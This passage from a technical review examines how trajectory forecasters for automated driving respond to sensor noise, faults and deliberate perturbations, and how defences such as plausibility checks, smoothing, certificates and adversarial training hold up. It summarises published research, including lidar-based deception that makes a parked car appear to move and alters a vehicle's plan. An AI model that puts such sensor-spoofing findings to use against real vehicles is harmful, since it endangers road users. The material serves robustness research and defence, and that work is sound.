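$$\frac{\sigma}{\Delta t^2}\sqrt{6-8\rho+2\rho^2}$$

For *ρ* = 0, this is Thiemann and colleagues' formula for independent errors. For *ρ* = 0.85, the result is a third as large. A test that adds independent errors to each position therefore overstates the jitter, which filters handle well, and understates the drift that they handle poorly.

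### Noise, late detections and missing maps

In *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023) tested prediction models against faults they had encountered when running such models in a real vehicle. The models predicted eight seconds of motion from one second of past motion in Waymo's driving data. The faults were a missing map, a late detection that left only the latest observation, and a 90-degree error in the last observed heading. The table gives the average displacement error of each model's best prediction, in metres. The last column shows the error with the wrong heading when the training data included such faults.

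| Model | No fault | Missing map | Late detection | Wrong heading | Wrong heading, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 | 8.83 | – |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 5.16 | 5.16 | 9.44 | 23.45 | 6.30 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 18.74 | 1.46 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 | 2.49 | 20.70 | 1.31 |

The largest increase, 1,444.8 per cent, was for MultiPath++ with the wrong heading. The learned models rotate the scene before predicting, so that the car always points the same way. With a 90-degree heading error, a car driving forwards appears to slide sideways, a motion that was not in their training data. The constant-velocity model does not use the heading, so it was unaffected and did better than all three learned models.

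That figure is for an extreme fault in every recording, so it doesn't show how much error to expect on an ordinary trip. But the failure was avoidable, because the other inputs still showed which way the car was moving. After retraining, MultiPath++ did as well with the wrong heading as without it. The impossible input therefore revealed a real weakness, although its importance depends on how often such large heading errors occur. Retraining hardly helped with late detections, where the error remained at 2.40 metres.

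In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) cite average localisation errors of more than 0.2 metres per frame for pedestrians. They limited their perturbations to 0.2 metres and searched for ones that made a forecaster predict a collision between two people.

Random noise averaging about 20 centimetres raised predicted collisions for one forecaster, D-Pool, from 7.3 per cent of scenes to 17.6 per cent. Optimised perturbations averaging only 4 centimetres raised them to 88 per cent. These perturbations were well within the size of ordinary errors, but a sensor is unlikely to produce those exact patterns by accident. The random-noise result is therefore a better guide to everyday performance, while the optimised result matters more if someone is deliberately deceiving the sensors.

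### Deliberate deception

Experiments have shown that such deception can affect driving decisions. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Lou, Zhu and colleagues misled a system that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, into predicting that a parked car would move.

In recorded scenes, the false prediction crossed the automated vehicle's planned path in up to 63 per cent of cases. In 400 simulated drives, more than half of the new plans involved sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. With data from a real test car driven at 5 or 10 kilometres an hour, the plan moved by more than a metre in 18 of 20 trials.

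*Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025 CVPR computer-vision conference) reported a larger effect in 50 recorded scenes. The false prediction crossed the planned path in 64 per cent of them, compared with 42 per cent for the 2024 method, and the plan moved by an average of 2.39 metres. On a second forecaster, however, the rate was 26 per cent, slightly below the 2024 method's 28 per cent.

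These "collisions" are overlaps between planned and predicted paths, not crashes, and the trials with the real car were slow. But the experiments are good evidence that an impossible track can pass through perception and change a plan. In the 2024 work, the parked car's apparent heading sometimes reversed from one frame to the next, an input that a test limited to drivable paths would exclude.

### Which limits belong to which cause?

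The right limits depend on what the tester assumes has caused the alteration.

| Assumed cause | Limits that apply | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| A person or vehicle moves differently | Kinematic limits, including grip and steering | The predictor mishandles a motion that could happen |
| Ordinary sensor noise | Measured size and persistence of errors, after tracking | The predictor is too sensitive to everyday errors |
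| A fault, such as a late detection or wrong heading | The pattern and frequency of that fault in the vehicle | Perception and prediction together don't tolerate the fault |
| Deliberate deception of a sensor | What the sensor can be made to report, and what passes the tracker and any checks | The whole chain has a security weakness |
| No stated cause, with positions moved freely | Only the chosen distance | A failing input exists, but it may never occur |

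To test sensor errors, the tester should alter the detections and run the tracker on them. With *Z* for the original detections and *e* for the error, the predictor receives

$$\tilde X=\mathrm{Track}(Z+e)$$

instead of *X* + *δ*. For ordinary noise, *e* should come from measured errors. For deception, a search may choose it, but only from errors that someone could cause.

A tester also can't justify an undrivable attack by calling it sensor noise afterwards. In the left-turn experiment of Schumann and colleagues, the free attack fed its altered positions directly to the forecaster, so the experiment doesn't show that a sensor would make such errors or that a tracker would pass them on.

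### How a plausibility check works

A plausibility check compares successive observations and rejects those that don't fit together. One of the simplest is the speed check in *VeReMi* (2018), which applies to messages in which vehicles broadcast their position and speed. It compares the speed a vehicle reports with the speed implied by its last two positions.

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, apply the idea to tracked objects. Their check calculates an object's acceleration and turn rate from two successive observations, and uses them to work out where the object should now be. After allowing for measurement error, it rejects the motion if any of these is true:

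- the object speeds up or brakes at more than 7 metres per second squared
- it turns by more than 90 degrees in 0.2 seconds
- its measured position is too far from the calculated one

In simulation, the check caught more than 95 per cent of occasional position errors larger than 0.4 metres, and fewer than 0.5 per cent of its results were false alarms. It couldn't detect a constant offset, because an object that always appears a metre too far away still moves consistently. Buerkle and colleagues therefore added a second check against the lidar data.

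### When the check rejects a real emergency

A car on a dry road can brake at about 9 metres per second squared, which exceeds the limit of 7. Whether the check rejects such a stop depends on the margin for measurement error. If each speed measurement has an error of *σ*<sub>v</sub>, the check rejects braking harder than

$$7+\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma_v}{\Delta t}$$

With an error of 1 metre per second and a tenth of a second between observations, the threshold is 21 metres per second squared. The check accepts the emergency stop, but it also accepts braking at twice the tyres' limit. With an error of 0.1 metres per second, the threshold falls to 8.4 and the check rejects the stop. Better sensors therefore make the check more likely to wrongly reject an emergency stop, unless the engineer also raises the limit.

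The consequences depend on what happens to the rejected data. Lou and colleagues tested a heading check that replaces implausible observations with ones extrapolated from earlier motion. It flagged 178 of 400 deceptive scenes and reduced the rate of false collision predictions from 40 to 25 per cent. But a car spinning on ice can turn faster than its steering allows, so the check could replace a real skid with normal driving. If a similar check on braking replaced half a second of a real stop at 9 metres per second squared with extrapolated motion, the car's estimated position would be 1.1 metres too far ahead and its estimated speed 4.5 metres per second too high.

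Other checks have similar problems. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) describes a check that treats small, fast objects as implausible, and notes that a partly hidden object can look too small. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) recommends judging failed checks over time rather than treating a single failure as proof of false data. That makes sense for deciding whether to trust another vehicle's messages, but in an emergency there may be no time to wait.

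In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Smart Cities Dive reports that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but didn't classify her as a pedestrian and changed its label for her several times. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, explains that each change made the software recalculate her path from scratch. Her movement was possible, but the software kept losing the history it needed to predict it.

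Uber's self-driving system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second because engineers had designed it to avoid extreme reactions to false alarms, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* describes. Braking at 7 metres per second squared for one second reduces a car's speed by 25 kilometres an hour.

A vehicle can wait longer to confirm some hazards than others. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a monitor that normally brakes only after a threat persists over several lidar scans, but brakes immediately if an object is already close and blocks enough of the vehicle's path.

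## Do defences hold against perturbations that obey the limits?

A plausibility check can reject a car that appears to brake at 40 metres per second squared, but not one that brakes slightly earlier than usual, because that motion is within the limits. Many defences built into forecasters have the same weakness. They remove jagged motion, so they do well in a test full of jagged perturbations but may do little against smooth perturbations.

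Suppose a smoothing filter replaces each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours, in a track sampled every tenth of a second:

| Perturbation | Largest shift before → after | Change in acceleration before → after (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| One position moved 20 cm | 20 → 6.7 cm | 40 → 6.7 |
| Neighbouring positions moved 20 cm in opposite directions | 20 → 6.7 cm | 80 → 27 |
| Steady extra braking of 1 m/s², after one second | 50 → 50 cm | 1 → 1 |

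The filter removes most of the jagged alterations and leaves the steady braking alone. If it removed gentle braking, it would also hide real drivers slowing down.

### Smoothing, augmentation and detection

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues trained forecasters on randomly altered data (augmentation) and smoothed tracks during both training and use. For forecasters that were already trained, they offered a detector that smooths a track only if the variance of its acceleration is above a threshold.

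They tested the defences on Apolloscape, assuming that the attacker knew about them:

| Defence | Error under attack | Error on unaltered tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and smoothing, with retraining | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing in use only | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing in use, detected tracks only | −12% | +6% |

The paper's introduction gives the reduction from augmentation and smoothing as 28 per cent. Smoothing only during use reduced accuracy because the forecaster had not been trained on smoothed tracks.

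The detector caught 88 per cent of the attacks but also flagged 27 per cent of ordinary tracks. If one track in a thousand were an attack, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for each attack it caught. It would probably also miss the gentle paths from SA-Attack.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the observed track, runs the forecaster on several noisy copies and averages the forecasts:

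$$g(X)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(X+\varepsilon_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of copies and *ε*<sub>i</sub> is noise with standard deviation *σ*. An attack often relies on a precise combination of small shifts, which the noise disrupts. The noise also blurs real details of the motion, so too much makes ordinary forecasts worse.

In 2026, Schumann and colleagues tested this defence, with 20 copies per forecast, against the drivable attacks on control inputs they had developed in 2025.

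They added the noise either to the positions or to the control inputs. In a track of twelve positions a tenth of a second apart, position noise of 0.25 metres produces errors in acceleration with a standard deviation of about 61 metres per second squared, so the forecaster receives copies that no car could drive. To produce roughly the same displacement through the controls, they set the acceleration noise to

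$$\sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt3\,\sigma}{\sqrt{H^3}\,\Delta t^2}$$

where *H* is the number of observed positions. For the same track, this is only about 1 metre per second squared.

The table gives the average displacement error in metres for noise of 0.25 metres, which was the lowest of the three levels tested and usually worked best. "Trained" means the forecaster also received the noise during training. Schumann and colleagues tried this only on the roundabouts.

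| Forecaster and setting | Noise added to | Unperturbed | Attack limit 0.25 m | Attack limit 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | Nothing | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
| | Positions | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 |
| | Controls | 0.637 | 0.749 | 2.563 |
| ADAPT, left turns | Nothing | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
| | Positions | 1.420 | 1.617 | 2.723 |
| | Controls | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.428 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Nothing | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
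| | Positions | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| | Controls | 0.533 | 2.822 | 4.880 |
| | Positions, trained | 0.300 | 1.171 | 1.724 |
| | Controls, trained | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | Nothing | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| | Positions | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.644 |
| | Controls | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
| | Positions, trained | 1.174 | 1.185 | 1.206 |
| | Controls, trained | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.685 |

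Position noise reduced Trajectron++'s error in every attack without retraining, and control noise did the same for ADAPT. The benefit varied widely. For Trajectron++, error fell by 57 to 72 per cent on roundabouts but only 1 to 4 per cent on left turns, which is too small to matter.

Adding the wrong noise can make a forecaster less accurate than adding none. On roundabouts, position noise more than doubled ADAPT's error under attack. Control noise at the highest level, 1 metre, raised Trajectron++'s error from 4.989 to 10.604 metres. A developer therefore has to test each combination of forecaster and noise before using it.

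The defence largely preserved accuracy on unperturbed data in three of the four cases, but on roundabouts the position noise nearly tripled Trajectron++'s error on such data, from 0.116 to 0.341 metres. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that the defence doesn't compromise accuracy on unperturbed data. With an attack limit of 0.25 metres, the defence would reduce the average error on roundabouts only if attacks affected more than about 6 per cent of tracks. Even if attacks were rarer, a developer might accept the higher average error if a single large error could cause a crash.

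Switching forecasters could help more than smoothing. On roundabouts, ADAPT with no defence had an error of 0.655 metres under attack, less than half the error of Trajectron++ with position noise and no retraining. Schumann and colleagues also concluded in their 2025 comparison of forecasters that a model's architecture and larger, more varied training data can reduce the effect of attacks.

The 2026 results may overstate the protection, because Schumann and colleagues don't report recalculating the attacks for the smoothed forecasters. In one case, with position noise of 1 metre, the strongest attack lowered ADAPT's error on left turns from 6.576 metres on unperturbed tracks to 5.716. A search that maximised the smoothed forecaster's error shouldn't lower it, so the attacks probably targeted the unsmoothed version. An attacker who knew about the noise could search for a path that raises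 the error on average across many noisy copies.

### What a certificate promises

A search can miss the worst perturbation, but randomised smoothing can also provide a certificate, which is a guarantee that covers every perturbation within a stated radius.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, applied this to pedestrians. Their method takes the median of the noisy forecasts instead of the mean. If the alteration *δ* is no larger than the radius *R*, each coordinate of the new median forecast *m* stays between two percentiles of the original noisy forecasts:

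$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X)\;\le\;m(X+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X)$$

Here *q*<sub>p</sub> is the value that a share *p* of the noisy forecasts fall below, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The radius is 0.1 metres. With noise of 0.2 metres, the bounds are the 31st and 69th percentiles. With noise of 0.4 metres, they are the 40th and 60th, but the forecast itself is less accurate.

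The bounds are narrower if a filter cleans each noisy copy before it reaches the forecaster. For the forecaster EqMotion, at a final error of 1.2 metres, the filter reduced the distance between the forecast and the edge of the bounds from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

The next table gives the final displacement error in metres for three forecasters. The last column shows how often another pedestrian was within the bounds.

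| Forecaster | Without smoothing | With smoothing | Worst case within the bounds | Possible collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly here, but the bounds are wide. In about half of the scenes, a collision is possible within them, although the smoothed forecasts predicted one in only about 10 per cent. The bounds are also approximate, because Bahari and colleagues estimate the percentiles from just 100 noisy copies.

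The certificate limits how far the forecast can move but doesn't show that the forecast is right. A forecaster that predicted the same path for every input would have perfectly tight bounds.

### Which motions does the certificate cover?

The radius limits the combined size of all the shifts in a track, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Bahari and colleagues use nine observed positions, 0.4 seconds apart:

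| Alteration | Combined size |
|---|---|
| One position moves 10 cm | 0.10 m |
| Every position moves 10 cm to the left | 0.30 m |
| The person walks 0.1 m/s faster throughout | 0.57 m |

The certificate doesn't require the altered motion to be feasible. At this sampling rate, however, a radius of 0.1 metres allows acceleration to change by at most 1.5 metres per second squared, which most pedestrians could manage. The larger problem is that the certificate doesn't cover the same person walking 0.1 metres per second faster.

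A larger radius covers that person but also includes motions that almost nobody could make. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the 2022 defences) reported radii of up to 0.73 metres in *TrajRS*. With 0.4 seconds between positions, that radius allows acceleration to change by up to 11 metres per second squared. The guarantee remains valid, but covering those motions may make it looser than necessary.

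*TrajRS* defines a forecast as safe if its error against the recorded future is below a threshold. If a share *p* of the noisy copies give safe forecasts, the radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

If the noise is 0.3 metres and 84 per cent of the noisy copies give safe forecasts, the radius is 0.3 metres. The theorem guarantees that for any alteration within this radius, at least half of the noisy copies would still give safe forecasts. It does not guarantee that the forecast the planner receives is safe.

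The radius of 0.73 metres is also less impressive than it looks. It is the most the method can certify with noise of 0.3 metres and 1,000 noisy copies, even if every copy is safe. Trajectron++ and the forecaster MID reached it on one pedestrian's track, with a threshold of 2 metres, about seven times their usual error. That comparison is inexact because their usual error is measured on only the best of 20 predictions, while the certificate covers all of them. Two other forecasters, AgentFormer and MemoNet, got no certificate until the threshold rose to 3 metres.

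The effect on accuracy varied too. As the noise increased to 1 metre, Trajectron++'s average error fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.26 metres, while MemoNet's rose from 0.21 to 0.59. The calculation requires the recorded future, so developers can use it to compare forecasters on old recordings, but a vehicle can't use it on the road.

A certificate over control inputs would fit vehicles better. The mathematics also works if the noise is added to acceleration and curvature, and the certified radius would then cover gentle changes that build up over several seconds. Schumann and colleagues leave certificates to future work.

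### Does training on impossible examples help?

Retraining on perturbed inputs is another common defence. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists several versions for trajectory prediction and notes that much of the research assumes an attacker with access to the model's inner workings. Unconstrained examples are much easier to generate than realistic ones, so training on them alone would save effort if it also protected models against realistic ones.

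Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether hardening a model with unrealistic attacks protects it against realistic ones in three areas of computing. For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words ("pKorly executed comedy") and the realistic one substituted synonyms. For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the unrealistic attack changed the measurements freely and the realistic one kept them consistent with each other. The table shows the percentage of realistic attacks that each model classified correctly.

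| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |

For text, unrealistic examples gave only 12 to 31 per cent of the improvement that realistic ones did, and using four times as many didn't help. For botnets, unrealistic examples worked just as well, although none of them obeyed the rules of real traffic. For malware, unrealistic examples brought little or no benefit. Realistic malware examples took about 45 seconds each to generate, compared with 0.002 seconds for unrealistic ones.

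Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the two kinds of attack are in the direction and size of their changes to the data. The malware attacks differed in both direction and size. Direction can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks' directions were about as similar for text as for botnets. The synonym attacks also produced more varied examples than the misspellings, which probably explains why misspellings gave only partial protection.

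This suggests that training on jagged motion is a poor substitute for training on smooth motion. A perturbation that moves twelve positions alternately forwards and backwards is almost at right angles to one that adds steady braking (their cosine similarity is about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction). Dyrmishi and colleagues didn't test motion, so the claim about training is only a prediction.

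In the roundabout experiment, Schumann and colleagues trained Trajectron++ with undrivable position noise of 0.25 metres, and its error under the 0.25-metre attack was 1.171 metres. When they trained it with control noise instead, the error was 0.487 metres. For ADAPT, the errors were 1.185 and 0.669 metres. The results favour realistic examples, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training, because each forecaster received the same type of noise in use as in training.

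### When the training examples teach the wrong motion

For human poses, Duan and colleagues recommend training on perturbed motion but warn against strong perturbations, which may break natural kinematics and disconnect the last observed pose from the recorded future. On Human3.6M, their largest limit lets a perturbation shift a joint about 16 millimetres along each axis. The joint would then need an extra speed of 0.4 metres per second to return to its recorded path in the next frame. A predictor trained on many such examples might learn that joints jump like this, but Duan and colleagues didn't run this training to find out.

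Their experiments suggest a different defence, teaching the predictor more about human movement. At the strictest perturbation limit, TrajectoryCNN's error 0.4 seconds ahead rose by 230 per cent when it was given 50 frames. The error of a version also trained to classify the action rose by only 68 per cent, though this advantage shrank as the perturbations grew. On unperturbed motion, that version's error was slightly higher, at 66 millimetres instead of 59.

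The timing of perturbations also matters in training. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to make a simulated humanoid robot fall. This attacker could distort the robot's sensor readings, terrain map and motor commands within fixed limits, but it was penalised for each moment it attacked. It therefore learned to wait until the robot was vulnerable, for example when it was about to climb stairs. The researchers alternated between training the robot and training the attacker.

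In simulation, robots that trained under constant attack became too cautious. At higher attack strengths, they did worse in undisturbed conditions than robots trained with domain randomisation, the usual method of varying the simulation at random. Robots trained with selective attacks lost much less performance. The penalty for attacking needed careful tuning because, when it was too high, the attacker rarely acted and the robot learned little.

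The team then compared selective attacks with domain randomisation on a real robot, with 20 attempts on each surface:

| Surface | Domain randomisation | Selective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The improvement on stairs, from 9 successful attempts to 17, is unlikely to be chance, but the difference on grass is only three attempts. These trials are better evidence than RIGID's test of its retrained policy, because the attacker used in training didn't produce the real surfaces. But the trials didn't include a robot trained under constant attack, so only the simulations support the claim that selective attacks work better. The study also concerns a robot's own balance, and a forecaster of human motion might respond differently.
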